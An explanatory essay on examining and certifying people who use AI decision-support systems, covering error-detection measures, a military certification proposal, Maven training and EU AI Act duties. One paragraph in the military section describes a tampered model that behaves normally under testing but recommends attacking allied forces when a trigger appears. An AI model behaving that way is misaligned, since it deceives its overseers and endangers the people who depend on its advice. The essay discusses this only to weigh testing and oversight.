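# Certifying the people who use AI decision-support systems, and whether trained users can spot invented facts and insecure code

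## What a certificate for AI users would have to show

An AI decision-support system is software that gives a person an analysis, a recommendation or a draft and leaves the decision to them. Many of these systems now run on language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text and write fluent answers to questions. The operator is the person who uses the system at work and accepts, changes or rejects its output. Some proposals, including one for the military, would require operators to pass an exam and renew their certification, much as pilots and airport screeners do.

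Suppose a patient who takes a blood thinner is about to have a tooth out and messages a physician to ask whether to stop the drug first. An AI system has already drafted a courteous, well-organised reply saying that the patient's cardiologist has approved a one-week pause, but the patient's record contains no such approval. The physician can send, correct or discard the draft, and nothing in its wording marks the false sentence. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a study of AI-drafted replies to patients in which physicians missed, on average, two thirds of the drafts that contained errors.

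The invented approval is a hallucination, a false or made-up statement that a language model presents as fact. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) define hallucinated information as information that departs from a source document, a policy, a body of evidence or the situation in which someone has to decide. This definition is useful to an examiner because it names what a person could check the information against. Programmers also face a different kind of error, insecure code, which may do its job but has a flaw an attacker could exploit. For example, a login page might admit every legitimate user but also let a stranger read the stored passwords.

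Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, makes people more likely to miss both kinds of error. The idea comes from aviation, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology, credits it to the psychologists Mosier and Skitka. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

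Automation bias is a tendency, while overreliance is the act of accepting AI output that is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who accepts a suggestion with a security hole despite knowing enough to refuse it. Underreliance means rejecting output that is right.

Organisations often respond to these risks by keeping a person involved in the decision. The European Union's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warns that adding a person does not by itself produce better outcomes. A certificate would be worth having if it were evidence that a particular person improves outcomes.

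### Attendance, knowledge, expertise and caught errors

Much of the evidence offered for competence with AI doesn't show it, and the weakest is a record that somebody attended a course. ICO's *Task 5*, guidance from the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, sets out what such a course should cover, including how machine learning works, where it fails, and the opposite biases towards deferring to the system and distrusting it. Organisations use the accompanying checklist to confirm that they have trained their staff on these points, but it includes no test of how many errors the staff catch afterwards.

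A stronger certificate would show AI literacy, meaning general knowledge of what AI systems do, how they fail and how to use them. A written paper could test this. AI literacy seems to be linked to catching errors, but only loosely. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), a study of how well people judge AI-generated video, participants who reported higher AI literacy did better at the task but also overrated their own ability. Literacy was self-reported, and judging video is very different from checking a clinical draft, but overconfidence would be a problem in someone whose job is to question AI output. Users can also know that models make mistakes without knowing which sentence is wrong. One experiment in the review by Blanchard and colleagues found that a standard warning that models make mistakes did not change how medical students took diagnostic advice from ChatGPT.

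A certificate could also show that users are well qualified in the subject at hand, as the physician with the blood-thinner message is. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested how experienced people handle flawed AI output in their own field. Twelve raters with teaching experience first scored 12 teaching videos alone, then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons and marked how far they agreed with each. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points off on a five-point scale, and kept only errors that a viewer could confirm from the video. They told the raters that the assistant could be wrong and that they should verify it, but did not mention the planted errors. If one planted error and one correct score were picked at random, the raters' marks would show less agreement with the error about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That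 is clearly better than chance but still some way from reliable. With so few raters and no novices for comparison, the study can't show what teaching experience adds.

Certification in the strict sense is a formal finding that a person or unit is competent, made after assessment against a set standard. Recertification repeats the assessment after a fixed time or a set event, such as a change of system. To assess whether people can catch errors, the examiner must seed AI output with known mistakes, as in the teaching study, so that every item has a right answer.

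### Why one score is not enough

Such an examination needs to measure both the detection rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the operator catches, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs that the operator wrongly flags or rejects. The detection rate is not enough by itself because an operator who rejects everything scores 100% on it, even though this makes the system useless to the employer. That operator would also have a false alarm rate of 100%, while both rates would be zero for an operator who accepts everything.

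Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse the detection of bad outputs using signal detection theory, a framework from psychology for studying how people judge whether something is present. The theory converts the two rates into sensitivity (d′) and a criterion (c). Sensitivity is how well a person tells wrong outputs from right ones, and the criterion is how much evidence the person requires before flagging an output.

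d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0. An operator who catches 70% of errors with 10% false alarms has a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about 0.4, which indicates a mild reluctance to flag. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), where the reviewers were AI models rather than people, illustrates the measures with a 99% detection rate and a 58% false alarm rate, which give a d′ of about 2.1 and a c of about −1.3. This reviewer has a higher d′ than the operator but rejects more than half of the good recommendations. A certificate that reported only one number, even d′, could therefore rank the two in the wrong order for most workplaces.

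Training can change how readily users accept advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 participants answered law-school admission logic questions or estimated quantities from pictures, first alone and then with a language model's advice. The researchers altered the advice by adding a disclaimer, highlighting uncertain passages, or leaving the final answer implicit. These changes reduced overreliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, which requires accepting good advice as well as rejecting bad advice. The changes would have looked successful on an exam that counted only the errors users caught.

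### Noticing an error and finding one

The physician could read the blood-thinner draft ten times without seeing anything wrong, because the evidence against it is in the patient's record. Even a suspicious physician would have to open the record to find the error. Blanchard and colleagues therefore separate skepticism (recognizing that an answer may need checking) from verification (checking it), and both from reliance (the answer's effect on the decision). They also split verification into attempts and successes, because people can look something up and still miss the error. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, but few measured skepticism or verification. So when participants accept a wrong answer, it is often unclear whether they never doubted it or doubted it and checked badly.

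Omissions make the clearest case for checking, because a clinical note that leaves out an allergy can still read well. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a test in which physicians reviewed AI-written clinical notes without the source document and caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions researchers had planted.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared ways of checking an AI system's answers. They asked 162 members of the public to judge facts that the system had supposedly extracted from science news articles. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant passages, and a third saw another AI's explanation of the answer. The detection and false alarm rates below are calculated from the accuracy and acceptance rates the researchers report.

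| What participants could consult | Seconds per correct judgement | Overall accuracy | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | about 74% | about 9% |
| Three retrieved passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | about 81% | about 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | about 41% | about 2% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant. Someone who compared only overall accuracy and speed would therefore choose the explanation, which was the fastest, and lose nearly half of the detection that the full article allowed. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues more generally that AI assistance can change how much evidence people require before accepting a claim, and so which errors they make, without changing their overall performance. The participants were not professionals and had little stake in the outcome, so the figures may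 not carry over to a hospital or a law office. The difference between the groups is stronger evidence, because the researchers assigned people to them at random.

Programmers usually check code by running it, which exposes programs that fail but reveals little about whether a working program is secure. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, said they often checked only whether the final result worked. One described checking a few functions and carrying on without reading the generated code. Habits also vary with the setting. In *Less Deliberate in Teams* (2026), students on individual assignments reported reasoning through the output by hand (69.9%), running tests (54.6%) and consulting the web or documentation (28.1%), while 12.2% did not verify it at all. On team assignments, 32.6% did not verify it, a difference that an exam taken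 alone would not detect.

An examiner has to decide what the candidate may consult, and should record whether they consulted it. The reason for a rejection also matters, because a generally suspicious reviewer will reject some wrong outputs by chance. *Beyond Accuracy* therefore counts separately the cases in which a reviewer rejects a wrong output and also names the fault that makes it wrong.

### When errors become rare

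Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, 5% of them wrong, and an operator with a 70% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate reviews them all. Of the 50 wrong outputs the operator catches 35 and misses 15. Of the 950 correct ones the operator wrongly flags 95. That makes 130 flags, of which 35, or 27%, are right. In general, if p is the share of outputs that are wrong, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate:

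share of flags that are right = pD ÷ [pD + (1 − p)F]

Now the supplier replaces the model with a better one that errs 1% of the time, and the operator's two rates stay the same. Of 1,000 outputs, 10 are wrong, and the operator catches 7 of them and misses 3. The operator also flags 99 of the 990 correct outputs, so 7 of the 106 flags are right, which is under 7%.

With the new model, 3 errors get through instead of 15, so the patients or clients are better off. But the operator now raises about fourteen false alarms for each error caught, up from fewer than three. Leaving aside the operator's time, the review is therefore worthwhile only if a missed error does more than fourteen times the harm of a false alarm, as it often will in medicine. Raw accuracy is no guide to whether the review is worthwhile, because a colleague who approves everything unread would judge 99% of the new model's outputs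 correctly, compared with about 90% for the operator.

Assuming that the operator stays the same is optimistic, because people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of trials with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in the criterion, meaning how readily people report a target, but no significant change in sensitivity. The effect was not significantly smaller in professional searchers. If the operator in the example kept the same d′ but became reluctant enough to flag only 2% of correct outputs, the detection rate would drop to about 40%, and the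 operator would miss 6 of the new model's 10 errors.

It is uncertain how far this applies to reading AI drafts. The pooled studies tested visual search, such as checking baggage X-rays and medical images, and the smaller studies tended to report larger effects. The shift was also stronger when people got immediate feedback on each item, and it disappeared or reversed in some related classification tasks without feedback. An operator who seldom learns which drafts were wrong may be closer to the no-feedback case.

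The mix of right and wrong items in a test matters for the same reason. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports that students missed 51.1% of cancerous blood cells when these made up 10% of the images. In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, the researchers held the share of cancerous cells in the working stream at 20%. They varied the mix of items on which people received feedback, and whether people answered with a plain label or a probability. People missed fewer cancerous cells in the working stream when half of the feedback items were cancerous than when a fifth were. People may therefore be more vigilant in an examination where half the outputs are wrong than in a job where one in a hundred is.

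A certificate earned on an older model records two rates, measured against that model's errors at the frequency the examiner chose. A new model changes the frequency and probably the errors too. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that mistakes become harder to detect as systems improve, because the output around them is more convincing, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) adds that verifying very accurate output can take the reader more effort even as the error rate falls. To be useful to an employer, the certificate would have to name the model, the share of seeded errors and the sources the candidate could consult, and a change of model would have to trigger recertification. The physician who caught 70% of the old model's errors may catch the same share of the ten per thousand that remain, but only a test with the new model's errors can establish this.

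## The proposal to examine and recertify military operators

Armed forces test aircrew before letting them use certain missiles, and some researchers want a similar test for people who act on military AI advice. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) propose examining operators involved in lethal operations and repeatedly certifying their units. Their paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *AI for Military Decision-Making*, covers software that helps commanders with tasks such as generating artillery targets, organising supplies and coordinating several units.

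### Why the operators need testing

A model often fails when conditions differ from those in its training data. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software trained to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston. It would not necessarily work in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different, and operators can't always tell when performance has dropped. Wartime training data is scarce, and the enemy has good reason to hide or fake it. Probasco and colleagues also worry about chat-based products presented as an all-purpose "battle buddy" that can identify enemy units, propose plans and send commands to a drone. People are likely to use such a product, without realising it, for tasks for which nobody has validated it.

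Language models hallucinate, and they can also invent a justification that fits what the user already expects. The authors cite research in which such explanations made people more willing to accept a wrong recommendation. An examination that showed candidates recommendations without reasons might therefore be easier than the job.

The paper also discusses deference to machines. It cites cases of people deferring to Patriot and Aegis, two American air-defence systems, and a US Navy project on how stress affects decisions that involve large amounts of data. It acknowledges that AI might help people under stress as well as mislead them, but predicts that organisations will make matters worse by assuming that faster software needs fewer people and less time.

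### One summary, two readers

Probasco and colleagues argue that a tool that summarises reports for a trained intelligence officer could not responsibly be given to a senior commander who lacks the background to spot its errors. For example, the tool might condense a day of field reports into one page and leave out a sighting of fuel trucks near a bridge. An officer who has followed that sector for weeks would expect fuel trucks before an attack and wonder why the page mentions none, but the page would look complete to the commander.

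The paper offers no experiment to support this claim, and the experienced teachers who rated flawed AI scores showed that expertise is only partial protection. Still, the reasoning is sound and matters for how a certificate is designed. A certificate would have to cover a person's competence with a particular tool on a particular kind of material, and seniority could not substitute for that. A course on how language models fail would not give the commander the missing weeks of background either. The commander would have to open the field reports or leave the summary to the officer, so part of the remedy is deciding who gets the tool.

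### Qualifying a person and certifying a unit

That decision is part of the first of the report's five recommendations, under which a commander would authorise a system for a given time, place and purpose, and could withdraw it when conditions change. The recommendation is modelled on the use of the Close-In Weapons System, a US Navy weapon that can fire on its own but that crews set to do so only under strict conditions.

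Individual operators would begin with study and experiment in safe settings, then build up practical experience. For those involved in lethal operations, the summary on CSET's website recommends that they "should" sit examinations, while the body of the report says only that examinations "could" accompany the training. The unit commander would award a qualification matched to the operator's role. An obvious weakness is that a commander who is short of operators has a reason to pass them. The report names the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery and maps, as an early leader in qualifying and certifying users.

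Probasco and colleagues then ask leaders to certify the whole unit's ability to carry out a commander's intent with the system. This differs from certifying individuals because a unit's procedures can change its results even when its members stay the same. Suppose two analysts both review every output and make independent mistakes. Each catches 70% of wrong outputs and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones.

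| Unit's rule for stopping an output | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Either analyst flags it | 91% | 19% |
| Both analysts flag it | 49% | 1% |

The individual scores are identical in both rows. Two people with the same training will probably miss many of the same errors, and either may relax because the other is also checking, so the pair would catch fewer than 91% of errors under the first rule. An examiner would have to watch the pair at work to find out how many they catch. The unit's result can also decline when a qualified analyst leaves or when headquarters halves the time for review, even if no certificate has expired.

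The authors want these assessments to be frequent or even continuous because conditions in the field keep changing. Units would log how they use the system and how well it works, then share the logs with data scientists, operations analysts and AI testing specialists. These experts could assess both the software and the unit, which would provide some check on a lenient commander.

The last two recommendations concern what happens after something goes wrong. Each unit would have a responsible AI officer, modelled on the safety officers many units already have, who would spread AI literacy and record incidents. Incident reports would go into a central, searchable repository, and the military would consider publishing some of them. Examiners could use real incidents from the repository as the seeded errors that a test needs.

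### What the proposal leaves open

The report doesn't set a pass mark or a fixed interval for renewal. It also doesn't specify what an examination would contain, whether candidates would face deliberately planted errors, or what would happen if a person or unit failed. A written test on how the software works would satisfy the recommendation as it stands.

A larger gap in the proposal is the lack of evidence that training works. Probasco and colleagues cite research on human bias, but no study in which trained operators caught more errors than untrained ones. They start from the premise that people are the last line of defence against misuse of these systems, which is a reason to want competent operators but doesn't show that a course can produce them. Trials of physicians trained in AI are more direct evidence, though physicians do a very different job. An examination could be useful even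 if training did little, because it would select people who are already good at checking a system's output.

### Two later papers

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe many of the same dangers but propose no examination or certificate. They point out that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that recommends targets to a person. They would extend the directive to make a named individual accountable for each engagement and to require operators to carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage. They would also train operators, commanders and technical staff to be aware of how the systems fail, which amounts to AI literacy.

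The duty to review assumes that a careful reviewer can recognise a bad target in the time available, which nobody can know without a test. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that defence officials say they used the Maven Smart System, the military's best-known AI decision-support system, to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of a campaign. That is about 21 an hour, or one every three minutes. Many people presumably worked in parallel, so each target probably received more than three minutes, but the rate indicates how fast-paced a test would have to be for its results to apply to such a campaign.

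Examining operators cannot address some of the failures described in the memo. Someone could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally during testing and recommends attacking allied forces only when a certain trigger appears. An alert operator might reject that recommendation, but an exam drawn from the model's ordinary output would not include one like it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways therefore also ask for research on securing and testing the models themselves.

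In July 2026, CSET returned to the subject in *Beyond Targeting*, where Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) look at two further uses for these systems, resupplying artillery with ammunition and planning air strikes. They write that training and certification, along with well-designed interfaces, could "at least partially" address automation bias, and that people as well as algorithms will need retraining. Yet none of their three recommendations mentions certification. The researchers ask the Pentagon to open up its data, copy the practices of units that already use AI well, and deploy the new tools in real operations so that people gain experience with them.

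Their list of risks supports testing better than their recommendations do. Officers may stop cross-checking information because they believe the system has already done it. The military also generally lacks tools to detect AI failures automatically or warn operators that an output is probably wrong, so operators have to find many errors unaided.

### What Maven users learn

Palantir develops Maven for the US government. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that it combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps, and that the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency put its active users at 20,000 in 2025. On 1 October 2026 a new licence opened it to every Marine Corps command, including the reserves. Terrill writes that Marines can find training materials on a secure website and that the Corps encourages each command to appoint someone to lead the rollout,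 but mentions no test.

The Army has gone further in organising its teaching. In March 2026 it was planning an eight-hour, hands-on operator course (Stenson, 2026, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*). The official in charge of the training plan told Stenson that Maven was "being fielded so fast" that instruction had to follow as quickly as possible. By June the operator course lasted six hours, according to *MCCoE Maven Smart System training prepares 166th RSG for upcoming missions* (2026), an article from DVIDS, the US military's media service. The article also lists courses for senior leaders and for soldiers who build applications inside Maven. It describes how instructors trained twelve soldiers of a support unit in Puerto Rico in the first week of June, just before an exercise that began on 7 June.

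Two other programmes are useful comparisons. Every Marine must take an online AI course by the end of 2026. A spokesman told Marine Corps Times that the course would promote awareness rather than technical expertise (*Marines mandate servicewide AI training by year's end*, 2026). The U.S. Army's *Fort Benning prepares Soldiers to fly, fight with drones* describes a course that leads to a formal qualification for soldiers who fly small drones.

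| Training | Length | Formal result described |
|---|---|---|
| AI course for all Marines | 45 minutes | Completion |
| Maven overview for senior leaders | 2 hours | None |
| Maven basic operator course | 6 hours | None |
| Maven basic builder course | 40 hours | None |
| Small-drone operator course | One week, with 22 hours of live flights | Qualification, then certification on the unit's own equipment |

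The Army's public accounts of Maven training mention no examination, pass mark or expiry date, though the Army may test students without saying so publicly, and the senior leaders' course is classified. The operator course described in those accounts concentrates on handling maps and layers of data, and someone could learn all of that and still accept a wrong target. Senior leaders get the shortest course, although in CSET's example they are the readers least able to spot an error. That may be reasonable if they leave the checking to their staff, but risky if they consult the system directly.

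The Army renews some certificates that involve Maven. *JMRC Trains World-Class OC/Ts* (Mackall, 2026) reports that in January 2026 a training centre in Germany included the system in recertification for its observers, the soldiers who assess and coach visiting units. An officer there said the training covered tasks that were "constantly changing and new". The observers might one day assess how well a unit handles AI advice, but a commander learns nothing about the unit's own operators from the observers' recertification.

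### Who would run the tests

A certification scheme needs people to write the tests, run them and study the results. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) takes that figure from a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO also found that 29 of 64 planned measures on responsible AI were incomplete in April 2026, and that the council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the office's restructuring.

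The Pentagon also cannot count on performance data from systems in use. GAO questioned officials from ten AI projects, and three of them did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few for a reliable estimate, and some were at an early stage. But CSET's plan depends on units sending performance data to specialists, and a project without monitoring would have little to send.

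The independent office that checks whether new weapons work has also shrunk. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its authorised civilian posts cut from 126 to 30, although the number had recovered to 45 by September. The list of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests or cancellation. It also reports that GAO identified a risk of undetected faults but no confirmed case. The office tests weapons in general and does not certify AI users, so its decline matters here mainly because it leaves fewer experienced testers to draw on.

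In 2026 the same office also took its annual reports off the public internet. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), an official said adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. The same worry would apply to the incident reports that Probasco and colleagues want the military to consider publishing. A repository open only to the military would still help its examiners, but outside researchers could not check whether certified units had fewer incidents.

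A more basic obstacle is knowing whom to examine. GAO had recommended that the Pentagon set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce. The department planned to assign codes to AI jobs by September 2026, but as of September 2025 it had given GAO no further information. Any such list would probably omit many of Maven's users, since they include staff officers and logisticians whose main job isn't AI.

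### The weapons comparison and its limits

The best argument for the proposal is that armed forces already require qualifications for using weapons, and it would be odd not to require one for choosing the targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a planner who finds two F-35 aircraft and two pilots free to attack a target with a long-range missile, the AGM-158B. The missile requires its own aircrew qualification, so the planner cannot assign the mission until someone confirms that both pilots hold it. The two authors want such records in the planning software, and the same records could show whether the person who approved the target was qualified to judge the AI's recommendation.

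The argument for testing operators is stronger when each one handles more work. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, an Army corps using Maven in 2022 needed only 20 people for targeting work that had required about 2,000 in 2003. Each person's judgement therefore affects, on average, about a hundred times as much of the work, and far fewer colleagues are there to notice a mistake. Analysts may also get less feedback than pilots, who tend to find out quickly when a missile fails to launch. An analyst who accepts a wrong target may never hear of it, and so learns little from ordinary experience. A test with known errors may be the only way to learn how well the analyst checks.

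The main objection is that software changes faster than any certification cycle. A missile qualification can stay valid for a while because the missile stays much the same, but Maven keeps changing, partly because its users add to it. DVIDS's *MTC instructors develop advanced Maven Smart System skills* (2026) describes a five-day course whose graduates should be able to build applications and AI agents for their units. The support unit in Puerto Rico designed its own dashboard and copied other Maven products from the unit it was about to replace. Two soldiers with the same Maven certificate could therefore be working with different tools that produce different errors.

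Maven is also taking over more kinds of work. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports the military's AI chief as saying Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. An examination on Maven as a whole would have to either cover all of that work or test only a small part of it. It would make more sense to examine an operator on one task, such as reviewing a target list, and to certify the unit on the tools it uses for that task.

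The objection rules out a certificate that lasts two years regardless of software changes. It applies less strongly to CSET's proposal, which asks for frequent or continuous assessment of units and could tie renewal to software updates instead of the calendar. But every renewal would need new examples of the updated software's errors and someone to score the answers, and the division that oversees responsible AI for the whole department had three staff.

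## European Union law: a duty to train without a duty to certify

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, so it does not cover a tool like Maven. Since February 2025, the Act has required most organisations that use AI at work in the Union to attend to their staff's AI literacy. In *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, a policy brief from the think tank interface, Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026) describe the Union as the first jurisdiction to impose such a duty across a whole economy.

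The duty applies to providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and to deployers, which use them professionally. A hospital that buys a drafting tool and a freelance copywriter with a chatbot subscription are both deployers. The Act uses the word "operator" only for companies and public bodies such as these. It refers to the person who reads the output as a member of staff or a contractor or, if the system is high-risk, as someone assigned to human oversight.

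### How Article 4 changed

Article 4 contains the literacy duty, and its wording has weakened since it first applied.

| Version | What organisations have to do |
|---|---|
| Applied from 2 February 2025 | Take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy |
| Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Nothing directly |
| In force since 27 July 2026 | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy, with no specific level guaranteed for any individual |

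The European Commission, which drafts the Union's laws, made its proposal as part of a package to simplify digital rules. Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* describes the proposal as a plan to replace the mandatory duty. Parliament and the national governments preferred to keep a softer duty. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records Parliament's vote for the agreed text on 16 June 2026. That text became the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

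The legislators give their reasons in recital 8, one of the explanatory passages before the articles. Organisations had reported that a strict duty did not suit every kind of provider and deployer, and data indicated that it added to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller firms. The legislators add that AI literacy should be a strategic priority regardless of legal duties and penalties. The recital doesn't identify the data or discuss whether the stricter duty had made staff better at noticing errors.

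Suppose a firm gives its staff a one-hour course, after which half of them still believe that a chatbot looks up every fact it states. Under the 2025 wording, an authority could have argued that this level of literacy was insufficient and that the firm could have done more. Now the staff's misunderstanding would no longer prove a breach, and the authority would have to criticise the course itself. It could still do so, because organisations must take account of what their staff already know, how they will use the system and whom it affects.

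The new Article 4 also requires the Commission to publish practical examples of compliance. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, which advises on the Act, must adopt recommendations that include common objectives. The Board could use these objectives to describe what a competent user should be able to do, but only as a recommendation.

### What regulators accept

Even the stronger version of Article 4 did not require a test. In *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers that the National Law Review dates to 7 May 2025, the European Commission said that organisations need no certificate and can keep an internal record of training. It also said that Article 4 does not oblige them to measure what employees know. *EU AI Act Article 4* (Clemens, 2026), a guide for freelancers, reports that the Commission kept its answer on certificates when it updated the page on 27 July 2026.

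Two of the Commission's other answers indicate that the expected standard is modest. A company whose staff write advertising copy with ChatGPT should tell them about specific risks such as hallucination. People with a degree or experience in AI development normally count as AI-literate without further training, though this depends on the tool and their qualifications.

Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, takes the same position under the amended text. According to its *AI literacy*, organisations need no external certification, standardised course or AI officer. The regulator recommends recording what each measure covered, how long it lasted and who took part. It also advises organisations to check regularly whether their training has met its objectives, and to offer refresher training when systems or uses change. One objective could be the number of errors staff catch, but the regulator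 leaves that choice to each organisation.

The penalties for neglecting AI literacy are uncertain. Cabral (2025) pointed out that the Act's list of fines did not include breaches of Article 4. National authorities can still impose penalties under their countries' laws, and the European Commission considers this more likely when there is proof that poor training led to an incident. The 2026 regulation also lets the Commission's AI Office fine the companies it supervises for breaching any applicable provision of the Act, which seems broad enough to include Article 4. This power mainly covers companies that build systems on their own general-purpose models, and very large online platforms and search engines, so a bank that buys its software from an outside supplier would normally answer to a national authority.

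This arrangement gives employers a good reason to keep training records. The Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it results in harm. After an incident, a list of courses and attendees helps the employer's legal defence, whether or not the courses taught attendees to find mistakes.

### Stricter rules for high-risk systems

The Act sets further requirements for high-risk systems. It classifies some systems as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and others because they are part of regulated products such as medical devices. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the changes marked, contains the two articles most relevant here. The 2026 regulation postponed the application of both articles without changing their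 wording.

Article 14 is mainly about how the provider builds and supplies the system. It must reach the deployer in a form that enables the people who oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for a person's decision
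- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Few laws mention automation bias by name, but awareness of it is a weak requirement, since warning medical students about mistakes did not change how they took ChatGPT's advice. A provider could plausibly meet Article 14's awareness requirement with good instructions and a well-designed screen, but neither would show that a particular overseer can spot a wrong recommendation.

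Article 26(2) requires the deployer of a high-risk system to assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority", as well as the necessary support. This is much stricter than Article 4. An employer who supports AI literacy has complied with Article 4 even if one employee learns nothing, but may have breached Article 26(2) by putting that employee in charge of a high-risk system. In its answers, the Commission adds that relying on the system's instructions for use isn't enough.

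Yet neither article requires an examination, a pass mark, a minimum detection rate or a renewal date. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources when they carry out the oversight measures. "Necessary competence" therefore has no fixed meaning until a regulator or court defines it. The Commission may supply some detail, because the 2026 regulation requires it to issue guidelines on Article 26.

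The Act comes closest to a performance safeguard in its rules on remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. Before the deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must each verify and confirm it. Because either of them can block a match, the rule should catch more false matches but also raise more false alarms, as with the two military analysts. But it doesn't set how well the reviewers must perform, and two reviewers who approve everything would block nothing. The Act also allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum where national or Union law considers the two-person requirement disproportionate.

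None of this applies yet. The rules for high-risk uses were due in August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2028. The European Union's legislators blame the delay on late technical standards and on governments that were slow to set up national authorities. Systems already on the market by the relevant date, and later copies of the same model, are exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

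### A bank that scores loan applicants

Suppose a bank adopts a credit-scoring system in January 2028, soon after its supplier first puts it on the market. The system recommends refusing an applicant because of two missed mortgage payments. But the missed payments were another customer's with the same name, as a loan officer would discover by opening the credit file.

| What the bank needs | Rule | What it reveals about the officer |
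|---|---|---|
| Measures to support AI literacy | Article 4 | Which training the officer attended, if the bank keeps a record |
| Suitable people assigned to oversight | Article 26(2) | Why the bank considers the officer competent |
| An assessment of the system's impact on fundamental rights, with its results sent to the authority | Article 27 | How oversight is supposed to work |
| The system's automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Article 26(6) | Possibly which cases the officer handled |
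| Notice to applicants that the bank uses the system | Article 26(11) | Nothing |

Article 26(2) doesn't expressly require a written file on each overseer, but without one the bank would struggle to explain to an authority why it chose this officer. If banks follow the governance rules in financial services law, the Act treats them as having met their duty to monitor the system, and they can store the logs with their other regulatory documents. These exceptions don't cover the choice of overseers.

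The bank does not have to prove that the officer has reached a specific level of AI literacy, has passed an exam or catches a given share of wrong recommendations. But the lack of a required literacy level does not excuse an incompetent overseer, because the sentence about individuals limits only the duty in Article 4. If the authority questioned the officer's competence, the bank could point to years of lending experience, a course on the system and written authority to overrule it. That would be a reasonable answer, but it would not show whether the officer opens the credit file.

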